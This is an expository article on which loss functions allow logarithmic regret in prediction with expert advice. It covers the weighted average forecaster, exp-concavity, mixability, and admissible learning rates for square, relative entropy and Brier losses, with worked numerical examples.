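# Which loss functions admit logarithmic regret in sequential prediction

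## The prediction game and the two meanings of logarithmic regret

In sequential prediction, a forecaster predicts a series of outcomes one at a time and learns each outcome before predicting the next. A weather service that issues a probability of rain every evening does this, and so does a program that compresses a file by predicting each symbol from the ones before it. A loss function measures the error of each forecast. In prediction with expert advice, the forecaster also sees the forecasts of a set of experts. Regret measures the forecaster's performance as its total loss minus the total loss of the expert with the smallest total.

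Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) showed in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* that, for a broad range of losses, the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee against N experts over n rounds is either of order ln N, however long the game lasts, or of order √(n ln N). Which of the two applies depends, roughly, on how strongly the loss curves.

Blackwell and Hannan studied forms of the prediction problem in the 1950s, in game theory and statistics. Information theorists reached it through data compression, and around 1990 Littlestone, Warmuth and Vovk developed the expert version in its present form in machine learning. According to the standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), these communities found many of the same principles independently and had trouble reading one another's work until the mid-1990s.

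### One round of the game

Each round runs as follows.

1. Each of the N experts announces a forecast. Call expert i's forecast fᵢ.
2. The forecaster, who has seen all N forecasts and everything from earlier rounds, announces a prediction p.
3. The outcome y appears.
4. The forecaster incurs the loss ℓ(p, y), and expert i incurs ℓ(fᵢ, y).

After n rounds, write L for the forecaster's total loss and Lᵢ for expert i's total. Then

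regret = L − min(L₁, …, L_N).

An expert can be a person, a computer model, a fixed rule such as "always predict 0.3", or a black box with private information. Experts may also copy or react to one another. The forecaster only needs to see their forecasts before making its own.

In this setting, "nothing at all is assumed" about the origin of the outcomes, as Haussler and colleagues put it, whereas classical statistics would suppose that they come from a stable random process. The sequence may be fixed in advance, random, or chosen by an opponent who reacts to the forecaster's past predictions. *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (2020) points out that no forecaster can then guarantee a small total loss, so the theory studies regret. When a sequence is hard for everyone to predict, the best expert also does badly, and the difference between the forecaster's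 loss and the expert's can stay small. The minimax regret is the smallest regret that any forecaster can guarantee against the worst outcomes and the worst advice. An upper bound on it holds for every sequence, not just on average.

Regret can be negative. If the outcome is 0.5 and two experts say 0.4 and 0.6, a forecaster who says 0.5 beats both.

### Five losses

Let predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Five losses matter in what follows:

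- square loss: (p − y)²
- absolute loss: |p − y|
- relative entropy loss: y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0
- logarithmic loss: −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0
- Hellinger loss: ½(√y − √p)² + ½(√(1 − y) − √(1 − p))²

Logarithmic loss is relative entropy loss with the outcome restricted to 0 or 1. Relative entropy loss also allows fractional outcomes, such as the share of a district that votes for a party, and is zero when p = y.

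The losses differ most in their treatment of confident errors. Suppose that the event happens (y = 1) and the forecaster had given it probability p:

| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Square | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hellinger | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | infinite |

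Absolute loss is proportional to the error. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the probability of guessing wrong when one guesses "yes" with probability p. Square loss penalizes small errors lightly and large ones heavily, since an error ten times as large gives a loss a hundred times as large. Like the other two, Hellinger loss never exceeds 1, but it rises most steeply when the prediction is almost completely wrong, so lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 when the outcome is "yes" still increases the loss considerably.

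Unlike the other losses, logarithmic loss is unbounded. It rises by 2.30 each time the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome falls by a factor of ten. If the forecaster gives probability zero to an outcome that then occurs, the total loss is infinite from then on.

Haussler and colleagues also note that, with yes-or-no outcomes, every loss in the table except absolute loss, which is linear in p, has a positive second derivative in p, so each equal increase in error adds more loss than the one before.

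### The weighted average forecaster

A natural way to use the experts is to average their forecasts and give more weight to those that have done well. The weighted average forecaster does this with exponential weights. Before each round, expert i has weight

wᵢ = exp(−η × expert i's total loss so far),

and the forecaster predicts

p = (w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N).

The learning rate η > 0 sets how fast an expert's weight falls as its losses accumulate. Updating takes little computation, because after each round the forecaster only multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × the loss that expert just incurred). The weights don't depend on the forecaster's own record, a convenience that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call the beauty of the exponential form.

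Suppose there are two experts, A and B, with square loss and η = 1/2. In round one, A predicts 0.8 and B predicts 0.3. Neither has a record yet, so both weights are 1 and the forecaster predicts 0.55. The outcome is 1. A loses 0.04, B loses 0.49 and the forecaster loses 0.2025.

The new weights are exp(−0.02) = 0.980 for A and exp(−0.245) = 0.783 for B, or 55.6% and 44.4% of the total. In round two A predicts 0.6 and B predicts 0.9, so the forecaster predicts 0.556 × 0.6 + 0.444 × 0.9 = 0.733. The outcome is 1 again, so A loses 0.16, B loses 0.01 and the forecaster loses 0.071. The total losses after two rounds are 0.20 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.274 for the forecaster, so the regret is 0.274 − 0.20 = 0.074.

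With η = 5 the forecaster would have moved much faster, giving A 90% of the weight after one round. Its second prediction would have been 0.629 and its regret 0.140. A large learning rate commits the forecaster to an early leader, which leads to high loss if that expert then predicts badly, while a small one leaves weight on bad experts for a long time. Most of the theory is about how large η can safely be.

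### The benchmark: a square root

For general convex losses with values between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the weighted average forecaster's regret is at most

(ln N)/η + nη/8.

The proof tracks the total weight W of the N experts, which starts at N. At the end, W is at least the best expert's weight, exp(−ηL), where L is that expert's loss. So ln W falls by at most ln N + ηL.

In each round, on the other hand, ln W falls by at least η times the weighted average of the experts' losses, minus η²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on bounded random quantities. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the averaged forecast is no greater than the average of the experts' losses, so ln W also falls by at least η times the forecaster's loss, minus η²/8. Adding up n rounds, comparing the two limits on the fall and dividing by η gives the bound.

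The first term, (ln N)/η, is the price of finding out which expert is best, and it favours a large η. The second collects the n allowances and favours a small one. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / n), where the bound becomes

√((n/2) ln N).

For n = 10,000 rounds and N = 10 experts, η is 0.043 and the regret is at most 107.3. That is about 0.011 per round, so the forecaster does nearly as well as the best expert on average. A hundred times as many rounds would raise this bound tenfold, to 1,073, while a hundred times as many experts would raise it only to 186.

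This choice of η requires knowing n in advance. A forecaster can avoid this requirement by shrinking η as the game goes on, but the bound is then modestly larger. With η = 2√(ln N / t) in round t, *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) gives the bound √(n ln N), which is 152 in the example.

The bound requires an upper limit on the loss. If losses run up to M instead of 1, rescaling them multiplies the bound by M. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even though it is among the easiest of the five losses.

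For convex losses in general, the figure of 107.3 cannot be improved by much, because absolute loss forces a regret of that order. The regret can still be smaller on easy data. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the forecaster knows the best expert's total loss L* in advance, a suitable η gives a regret of at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. When some expert is perfect, this is just ln N, even for absolute loss. This result depends on the sequence, though, and the square root returns when no expert is perfect. Removing it for every sequence requires the loss itself to offset the η²/8 allowed for each round, which a sufficiently curved loss does (the exact condition is exp-concavity).

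### Against N experts, against a continuum

Without the second term, there is no reason to shrink η towards zero, so the forecaster can keep it fixed, and the regret is at most (ln N)/η. This is the first meaning of "logarithmic regret", which is a bound of the form c ln N, where the constant c depends on the loss but not on n. György and colleagues list η = 1/2 for square loss and η = 1 for relative entropy loss. With ten experts, these values give bounds of 4.6 and 2.3 after ten thousand rounds, where the benchmark gave 107.3, and the same two bounds hold after ten million rounds. Some papers, including *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014), call this constant regret, which is arguably a better name because the bound is logarithmic only in the number of experts.

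The second meaning applies when the forecaster competes with infinitely many experts, such as all constant forecasts between 0 and 1, or all linear functions of some measurements. The bound c ln N is then infinite and gives no guarantee, but the forecaster can often achieve regret that grows like ln n, where n is the number of rounds. This regret increases without limit, but very slowly.

A grid of experts connects the two meanings. Under square loss, if the outcomes average ȳ, the best constant forecast in hindsight is ȳ, and any other constant p loses exactly n(p − ȳ)² more over the whole game. Suppose n = 10,000 and the experts are the 101 constants 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. One of them lies within 0.005 of ȳ and so loses at most 0.25 more than the best constant. The regret is at most 2 ln 101 ≈ 9.2 against the 101 experts, and therefore at most 9.5 against all constant forecasts.

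The spacing of 0.01 is 1/√n, which is about right. With a spacing of 0.1 there are only 11 experts, but the nearest one's total loss may be 25 higher than that of ȳ, and the guarantee worsens to about 30. With a spacing of 0.0001 the rounding adds almost nothing to the loss, but there are 10,001 experts and the guarantee is 18.4. Forecasts that differ by much less than 1/√n have nearly the same total loss after n rounds, so there is no point in counting them as separate experts.

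One parameter therefore needs about √n grid points, and d parameters need about n^(d/2). A smooth family with d parameters acts roughly like n^(d/2) experts, and c ln N turns into

c × (d/2) ln n.

The idea comes from data compression. Haussler and colleagues credit it to Rissanen, who showed that under logarithmic loss such a grid can replace a smooth continuous family with essentially no loss of performance. Since c = 1 there, the regret is about (d/2) ln n, which is optimal apart from an additive constant. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* reaches the same figure by counting message length. Writing each parameter to a precision of 1/n is more precise than necessary, and a precision of about 1/√n halves the length to ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, or 6.6 bits for n = 10,000. *Detecting Signs of Model Change with Continuous Model Selection* (2023) gives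 a sharper result for logarithmic loss. Under regularity conditions, the minimax regret equals the logarithm of the number of representative points at resolution 1/√n, up to a bounded error.

The word "roughly" is needed partly because an even grid does not work for logarithmic loss near 0 and 1. If an event happens once in 10,000 rounds, the best constant prediction is 0.0001. The grid point 0.01 loses about 95 more than that in total, and the grid point 0 loses infinitely more, so the points have to be closer together near the ends. The exponent also depends on what one knows about the loss. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) uses only a bound on the loss's slope to control the rounding error. Rounding a point by δ may then add loss proportional to δ in every round, rather than δ² as in the square loss example. The grid therefore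 needs a spacing of order 1/n and about n^d points. This doubles the logarithm of the number of points, which is still of order d ln n.

The grid is also impractical with more than a few parameters. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, even the coarser spacing requires 10²⁰ experts. The logarithm of that number is only 46, so the regret would be small, but no computer could store the weights.

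## Exp-concavity and the bound (ln N)/η

To remove the square root from the regret bound, the averaged forecast has to do somewhat better in every round than convexity alone guarantees, and exp-concavity is the condition under which it does. A loss ℓ is η-exp-concave, for some η > 0, if for every outcome y the function

F(p) = exp(−ηℓ(p, y))

is concave in the prediction p. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points.

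After outcome y, the weighted average forecaster multiplies the weight of an expert who predicted p by F(p). For example, under square loss with η = 1/2 and outcome 1, an expert who predicted 0 keeps a fraction 0.607 of its weight and an expert who predicted 1 keeps all of it, for an average of 0.803. An expert who predicted 0.5 keeps 0.882. Exp-concavity means that an expert who predicts the midpoint of two forecasts keeps at least the average of the fractions kept by the experts who made those forecasts.

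### The derivative test

For a loss with two derivatives in p, the condition takes a simpler form. Differentiating F twice gives

F′ = −ηℓ′F

F″ = ηF(η(ℓ′)² − ℓ″).

Since η and F are positive, F″ ≤ 0 exactly when

ℓ″ ≥ η(ℓ′)².

An exp-concave loss must curve wherever it slopes, and doubling the slope quadruples the curvature required. Where the slope is zero, convexity is enough. A sloping straight line has no curvature and fails for every η > 0, so absolute loss is not exp-concave. The largest η that a loss allows is the smallest value of ℓ″/(ℓ′)² over all predictions and outcomes with a non-zero slope.

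The fourth-power loss (p − y)⁴, for example, has ℓ′ = 4e³ and ℓ″ = 12e², where e = p − y is the error. The test is then 12e² ≥ 16ηe⁶, or η ≤ 3/(4e⁴), so it holds with η = 3/4 when errors lie between −1 and 1. The loss has no curvature at e = 0, but the test still holds because the slope shrinks faster than the curvature near that point.

When the prediction is a vector, the gradient g takes the place of the slope, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second partial derivatives, takes the place of ℓ″. Koolen (2024), in *Machine Learning Theory 2024*, states the general condition as

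H ⪰ η g gᵀ,

which means that vᵀHv ≥ η(g·v)² for every direction v. Here g·v is the slope along v and vᵀHv is the curvature along v, so this is the one-dimensional test applied along every straight line. In directions at right angles to the gradient, the right-hand side is zero and the loss may be completely flat.

### The one-step inequality

Before a given round, let vᵢ be expert i's share of the total weight, so that the shares add up to 1 and the forecaster predicts p = v₁f₁ + … + v_N f_N. Jensen's inequality extends the definition of concavity from two points to any weighted average. The value of a concave function at the average is at least the average of its values:

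exp(−ηℓ(p, y)) ≥ v₁ exp(−ηℓ(f₁, y)) + … + v_N exp(−ηℓ(f_N, y)).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −η, which reverses the inequality, gives

ℓ(p, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln(v₁ exp(−ηℓ(f₁, y)) + … + v_N exp(−ηℓ(f_N, y))).

The right-hand side is the mix loss for the round. It lies between the experts' smallest loss and their weighted average loss. It is close to the average when η is close to zero, and falls towards the smallest loss as η grows.

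The derivative test can be explained by a short calculation. Suppose the experts' forecasts are close together and have weighted variance V. Because the loss is curved, the averaged forecast has a loss about ½ℓ″V below the experts' average loss. The mix loss is about ½η(ℓ′)²V below that same average. The averaged forecast's loss is therefore no greater than the mix loss if ℓ″ is at least η(ℓ′)².

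For losses between 0 and 1, the mix loss is at most η/8 below the average loss, which gives the term nη/8 in the square-root bound. This term disappears when the loss is exp-concave.

### The proof

Let W₀ = N be the total weight at the start and W_t the total after round t. Because the forecaster multiplies each weight by exp(−η × that expert's loss), the weighted mean inside the mix loss is the new total weight divided by the old one. So

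mix loss in round t = −(1/η) ln(W_t / W_(t−1)) = (1/η)(ln W_(t−1) − ln W_t).

When these are added over n rounds, every intermediate logarithm appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves

total mix loss = (1/η)(ln N − ln W_n).

As in the proof of the square-root bound, the final total is at least any single expert's weight, so W_n ≥ exp(−ηLᵢ) and −ln W_n ≤ ηLᵢ for each expert i. Since the forecaster's loss is at most the mix loss in every round,

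L ≤ total mix loss ≤ Lᵢ + (ln N)/η.

This holds for every expert, including the best one, so the regret is at most (ln N)/η.

The forecaster doesn't need to know n, and the guarantee holds after every round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that the proof doesn't assume a bounded loss, so it covers logarithmic loss. The predictions don't have to be single numbers, and *Robust Online Classification* (2023) uses the same argument for experts who each predict a probability distribution over several outcomes.

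The proof requires the weights to use a learning rate η at which the loss is exp-concave. Suppose that two experts with equal weights predict 0 and 1 under square loss, and the outcome is 1. The forecaster predicts 0.5 and loses 0.25. The one-step inequality requires this loss to be at most the mix loss. It holds at η = 1/2, where the mix loss is 0.438, but fails at η = 5, where the mix loss is 0.137, so the proof does not work for that learning rate.

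The proof uses exp-concavity only in the one-step inequality, and the cancellation works for any loss. A rule other than averaging could therefore give the same bound, provided its loss never exceeded the mix loss. A loss is called mixable when such a rule exists. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) notes that every exp-concave loss is mixable, with a learning rate at least as large.

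The more general idea came first, in Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990), which constructed a strategy that generalizes both Bayes' rule and the Weighted Majority algorithm, in which experts vote and lose weight when they are wrong. Mehta's *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) credits Vovk with the bound (ln N)/η for mixable losses, and Kivinen and Warmuth (1999) with the first explicit treatment of exp-concave losses. Kivinen and Warmuth showed that a plain weighted average of the experts' predictions is enough for exp-concave losses, though with a somewhat larger constant.

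### Three rounds with two experts

We can check the previous section's example, with experts A and B, square loss and η = 1/2, against the theory. We add a third round in which A predicts 0.1, B predicts 0.6 and the outcome is 0.

| Round | A | B | Outcome | A's share | Forecast | Forecaster's loss | Mix loss | Experts' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 50.0% | 0.550 | 0.2025 | 0.2524 | 0.2650 |
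| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 55.6% | 0.733 | 0.0712 | 0.0920 | 0.0934 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 53.7% | 0.331 | 0.1097 | 0.1643 | 0.1719 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.3834 | 0.5087 | 0.5303 |

In round two, A loses 0.16 and B loses 0.01, so A's weight is multiplied by exp(−0.08) = 0.923 and B's by exp(−0.005) = 0.995. The mean of these factors, weighted by the shares, is 0.955, so the mix loss is −2 ln 0.955 = 0.092. The forecaster's loss is 0.071, so the inequality holds, as it does in the other two rounds. Averaging the forecasts puts the forecaster's loss 0.0222 below the experts' weighted average loss, when a reduction of 0.0014 would have been enough to match the mix loss.

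After three rounds, A's total loss is 0.21 and B's is 0.86. Their final weights are exp(−0.105) = 0.900 and exp(−0.43) = 0.651, which add up to 1.551. The total mix loss should therefore be −2 ln(1.551/2) = 0.509, which matches the table. The regret is 0.3834 − 0.21 = 0.173, and the bound is 2 ln 2 = 1.386.

Much of the gap comes from the last step of the proof, which ignores B's remaining weight. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) avoids this loss by following the shares. In each round, the 2017 paper shows,

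forecaster's loss − expert i's loss ≤ (1/η) ln(expert i's new share / its old share).

If the forecaster does worse than an expert in some round, that expert's share of the weight must rise. A share cannot exceed 1, so the forecaster can fall only so far behind. Over all rounds, the regret against expert i is at most 1/η times the logarithm of the factor by which its share has grown. A's share grew from 50% to 58.1%, a factor of 1.161, so the regret against A is at most 2 ln 1.161 = 0.299. The regret could reach the full 1.386 only if A ended with nearly all the weight.

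The same reasoning gives a better bound when K of the N experts are good. The forecaster's total loss exceeds the average total loss of those K by at most (1/η) ln(N/K). With 1,000 experts, of whom 100 are good, and η = 1/2, this bound is 4.6, whereas the bound against the single best expert is 13.8. Adding many near-copies of a good expert therefore does little harm, even though it increases N.

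### Unequal starting weights

The forecaster may have reason to trust some experts more than others before the game begins. Let expert i start with weight qᵢ, where the starting weights add up to 1. Its weight after n rounds is then qᵢ exp(−ηLᵢ), and the initial total is 1 instead of N. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + (1/η) ln(1/qᵢ) for every expert i.

Equal weights of 1/N give the earlier bound. If a forecaster with ten experts and η = 1/2 gives half the weight to one trusted expert and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the bound against the trusted expert falls from 4.6 to 1.4, and the bound against each of the others rises to 5.8. Trusting the wrong expert loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the weight. Even for an expert who starts with one millionth of the total weight, the bound is 27.6, regardless of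 the number of rounds.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi interpret (1/η) ln(1/qᵢ) as a penalty. Giving expert i a starting weight of qᵢ has the same effect as giving every expert a starting weight of 1 and adding the penalty to expert i's loss before the first round. The forecaster's total loss is then at most the smallest sum of loss and penalty among the experts.

This version also allows an infinite list of experts, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weights can't all be equal, but unequal weights can still add up to 1. For example, let expert k predict that today's outcome will repeat the outcome of k days ago (or 0.5 if the record doesn't go back that far), and give it weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the weights add up to 1. Under square loss with η = 1/2, the regret against expert k is at most 2 ln(k(k + 1)). This bound is 8.1 for the weekly rule (k = 7) and 23.6 for the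 yearly rule (k = 365).

No single number bounds the regret against the whole list, because the penalty grows without limit as k increases, but the bound against any one expert does not depend on n. The forecaster can handle the infinite sum here because, on day t, all the rules with k ≥ t have predicted 0.5 every day so far and can be treated as one expert with starting weight 1/t.

### What changes the learning rate and what doesn't

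Every exp-concave loss is convex, because ℓ″ ≥ η(ℓ′)² makes ℓ″ at least zero. The converse is false, as absolute loss shows.

A loss that is exp-concave for one η is also exp-concave for every smaller η, because the derivative test is easier to satisfy when η is smaller. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) proves this without derivatives. Replacing η with a smaller η′ raises F to the power η′/η, and raising a positive concave function to a power between 0 and 1 keeps it concave. The admissible learning rates therefore run from zero up to some maximum. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi recommend using the maximum because it makes the bound (ln N)/η smallest.

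Multiplying the loss by a constant c > 0 divides the admissible learning rate by c, because exp(−(η/c) × cℓ) equals exp(−ηℓ). The forecaster makes the same predictions, and both its regret and the bound are multiplied by c. The constants for two losses are therefore comparable only if the losses have comparable scales. For example, some authors define square loss as ½(p − y)², which allows η = 1 instead of 1/2. This reduces the bound from 2 ln N to ln N without changing the forecaster's predictions.

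Adding to the loss a term that depends only on the outcome changes neither η nor the regret. It multiplies F by a positive constant, which preserves concavity, and it adds the same amount to the losses of the forecaster and every expert.

### Strong convexity

A loss is λ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least λ > 0 everywhere, in every direction. If its slope also never exceeds G in size, then

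ℓ″ ≥ λ = (λ/G²) × G² ≥ (λ/G²)(ℓ′)²,

so the loss is exp-concave with η = λ/G². *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) gives the same argument for vectors, with G as a bound on the length of the gradient.

When predictions and outcomes are points in a ball of radius r, square loss has curvature 2 in every direction. Two points in the ball are at most 2r apart, so the gradient has length at most 4r, and η = 2/(16r²) = 1/(8r²). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set this value as an exercise. Doubling the radius divides η by four and multiplies the regret bound by four. If the errors have no limit, square loss is still strongly convex, but its gradient is unbounded, so it isn't exp-concave for any η.

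λ/G² can be far below the η that a loss allows, because it combines the smallest curvature with the largest slope, even if they occur at different predictions. For logarithmic loss with predictions restricted to between 0.01 and 0.99, the slope reaches 100 at one end of the range and the curvature falls to about 1 at the other, so the formula gives η of about 0.0001 and, for ten experts, a regret bound of roughly 23,000. But logarithmic loss is steep only where it is also strongly curved, so it allows η = 1, which gives a bound of 2.3.

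A loss can be exp-concave without being strongly convex. Koolen places exp-concavity between convexity and strong convexity, and gives as an example the square loss of a linear predictor, (u·x − y)², where x is a list of measurements and u is the list of coefficients to choose. With two or more coefficients, some changes to u leave u·x the same. The loss is constant in those directions, so it is not strongly convex for any λ > 0. It still passes the derivative test for exp-concavity there because its slope is also zero. In the remaining direction, the test is the same as for ordinary square loss, so η = 1/2 works as long as the prediction errors stay between −1 and 1.

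*Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) proves the general version. If a loss applies a linear map to the parameters and then a λ-strongly convex function with gradients bounded by G, it is exp-concave in the parameters with η = λ/G², even if the map discards some directions. According to Mehta, every exp-concave loss known in 2016 had a similar form, with a strongly convex function applied to a single linear combination u·x.

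## Admissible learning rates for square loss and relative entropy

For most losses, a short calculation with the derivative test ℓ″ ≥ η(ℓ′)² gives the largest learning rate. This rate depends on how large the errors can get for square loss, while η = 1 works for relative entropy loss no matter how badly an expert predicts.

### Square loss

Square loss has ℓ′ = 2(p − y) and ℓ″ = 2, so the test becomes 2 ≥ 4η(p − y)², or

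(p − y)² ≤ 1/(2η).

Predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the inequality holds for all of them exactly when η ≤ 1/2, and the regret is at most 2 ln N.

The function F(p) = exp(−η(p − y)²) is a bell curve centred on the outcome y. It is concave within a distance of 1/√(2η) from the peak and convex beyond it. At η = 1/2 that distance is 1, so F is concave on the whole interval from 0 to 1 wherever the outcome falls in it. A larger η makes the bell narrower, so when the outcome is at one end of the interval, forecasts near the other end lie in the convex part.

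If predictions and outcomes lie in an interval of width R, the same test gives

η ≤ 1/(2R²), and a regret of at most 2R² ln N.

Suppose that the daily temperatures at a weather station, and all forecasts of them, stay within a span of 40 degrees. Then the learning rate η can be at most 1/3200, and at that rate the regret against the best of ten experts is at most 3200 ln 10, or about 7,368 squared degrees. Over ten years of daily forecasts, this averages about 2 squared degrees a day. The square-root bound for the same ten years, with losses of up to 1,600 squared degrees a day, is about 104,000 squared degrees.

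Such a small η makes the forecaster slow to shift weight toward the better expert. If one expert is typically off by 2 degrees and another by 5, their losses differ by 21 a day, and the ratio of their weights takes about 150 days to change by a factor of e.

The derivative test only involves the errors, so R can often be replaced by a smaller bound on them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* that half the square loss is exp-concave with η = 1/B² if errors never exceed B, which means η = 1/(2B²) for the full square loss. If no forecast at the weather station is ever off by more than 10 degrees, η can be 1/200, the bound for ten experts drops to 461, and the same change in the weights takes ten days.

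When the forecaster knows the range of the outcomes but not of the experts' forecasts, it can move any forecast that lies outside that range to the nearest endpoint. This never increases the expert's loss, so a guarantee against the adjusted experts also holds against the original ones.

The range may also change from round to round. *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1994) handles this by dividing each error by the width of that round's range, which the forecaster must know before predicting. The rescaled errors are at most 1, so with averaging and η = 1/2 the regret in rescaled losses is at most 2 ln N. However, rescaling makes the same error count more in rounds with a narrower range. If temperatures span 10 degrees in summer and 30 in winter, an error of one degree counts nine times as much in summer.

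With no limit on the errors, no η > 0 works, and no other method of prediction helps either. Haussler and colleagues prove this with a single round and two experts, who predict −R/2 and R/2. If the forecaster's prediction is negative, the outcome is R/2 + √K, and otherwise it is −R/2 − √K. The better expert loses K. The forecaster is on the wrong side of zero, or at zero, and loses at least

(R/2 + √K)² = K + R√K + R²/4.

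Its regret is therefore at least R√K + R²/4, which grows without limit as K does. For example, if the experts predict −1 and 1 and the outcome is 101, the better expert loses 10,000 and a forecaster that predicted 0 loses 10,201.

### Relative entropy loss

Relative entropy loss has

ℓ′ = −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p)

ℓ″ = y/p² + (1 − y)/(1 − p)².

A random variable that equals −1/p with probability y and 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − y has mean ℓ′, and its square has mean ℓ″. The mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so ℓ″ ≥ (ℓ′)² and the test holds with η = 1. The difference ℓ″ − (ℓ′)² is the variance, y(1 − y)/(p²(1 − p)²). It is zero when y is 0 or 1, so no η above 1 passes.

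The function F leads to the same limit. Up to a positive factor that depends only on y and η,

F(p) = p^(ηy) (1 − p)^(η(1−y)).

F is concave exactly when neither exponent is greater than 1. This allows η up to 2 for an outcome of 1/2, but only up to 1 for outcomes of 0 and 1. For y = 1, F is p^η, which is concave when η is below 1, linear when η = 1, and convex when η is above 1.

Jensen's inequality is an equality for linear functions. Under logarithmic loss with η = 1, the forecaster's loss therefore equals the mix loss in every round, and the regret against any expert is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which that expert's share of the weight has grown. If one of ten experts ends with a total loss at least 5 lower than that of any other, its share rises from 10% to at least 94%, so the regret against it is between 2.24 and the bound of 2.30. Regret under logarithmic loss is close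 to the bound whenever one expert is clearly the best, while regret under square loss can be well below its bound, as in the three-round example.

The equality also means that only one prediction will work for the forecaster. Let r be the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The mix loss is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. To keep its loss from exceeding the mix loss, the forecaster must predict a probability p that is at least r in the first case and at most r in the second. So p must equal r, as Haussler and colleagues note.

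### Fractional outcomes and several outcomes

Relative entropy loss with a fractional outcome can be split into two parts:

ℓ(p, y) = [−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] − H(y), where H(y) = −y ln y − (1 − y) ln(1 − y).

The part in square brackets is a weighted average of the two possible logarithmic losses. The entropy of the outcome, H(y), does not depend on the prediction, so it cancels from the regret.

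Suppose a party wins 60% of the vote in a district where the forecaster predicted 0.5 and an expert predicted 0.7. Their relative entropy losses are 0.0201 and 0.0226. Without the entropy term, the losses are 0.6931 and 0.6956, but the difference is still 0.0025. The bound of ln N is therefore the same for vote shares as for yes-or-no outcomes.

With more than two possible outcomes, the prediction is a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_M that add up to 1. If outcome k occurs, the logarithmic loss ℓ is −ln p_k, so exp(−ℓ) is p_k. This is linear in the prediction, so the limit is still η = 1 however large M is. If the outcomes are fractional, such as the vote shares of M parties, exp(−ℓ) is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities. Geometric means are concave, so η = 1 also works for fractional outcomes.

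The usual extension of square loss to several outcomes is the Brier loss, which adds up the squared errors over all M probabilities. *Robust Online Classification* shows that this loss is exp-concave with η = 1/4. Its gradient is 2(p − q), where q has a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and its curvature is 2 in every direction. Two lists of probabilities are at most √2 apart, so the squared slope is at most 4 × 2 = 8 in any direction. Exp-concavity requires the curvature to be at least η times the squared slope, so 2 ≥ 8η gives η ≤ 1/4. The slope reaches its maximum when one outcome is predicted with certainty and another occurs, so 1/4 is the largest possible η. With two outcomes, the same error appears in both probabilities, so the Brier loss is 2(p − y)², and its η is half that of (p − y)² because the loss is doubled.

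### Why the range matters for one loss and not the other

Suppose that the experts forecast yes-or-no events with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest error is then 0.6 instead of 1, so square loss allows η = 1/(2 × 0.36) = 1.39, and the regret constant falls from 2 to 0.72. Under logarithmic loss, when the event happens, ℓ″ and (ℓ′)² both equal 1/p². Their ratio is 1 at every p, so the narrower range of forecasts leaves the constant at 1.

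Exp-concavity depends on a loss's curvature relative to its slope, not on the size of the loss. This is why the constant for square loss depends on the range, even though the loss never exceeds 1 on this scale, while the constant for logarithmic loss, which is unbounded, does not. Square loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so its slope outgrows its curvature when errors become large. Logarithmic loss becomes steeper without limit as p approaches zero, but its curvature increases along with its slope.

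Exp-concavity doesn't require a bounded set of predictions either. *Online Learning* (2019) gives the example −ln(x + 1), which is exp-concave with η = 1 for all x ≥ 0, since exp(−ℓ) is the straight line x + 1. Li and colleagues give a financial example, the loss −ln(r·w), where r lists the factors by which asset prices change and w lists the fractions of an investor's money in each asset. This loss also has η = 1, however much the prices move, because exp(−ℓ) = r·w is linear in w.

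This depends on the forecaster averaging the probabilities themselves. Logistic loss is logarithmic loss for a probability computed from an unbounded score. If the forecaster averages the scores instead, the limit on η again depends on their range.

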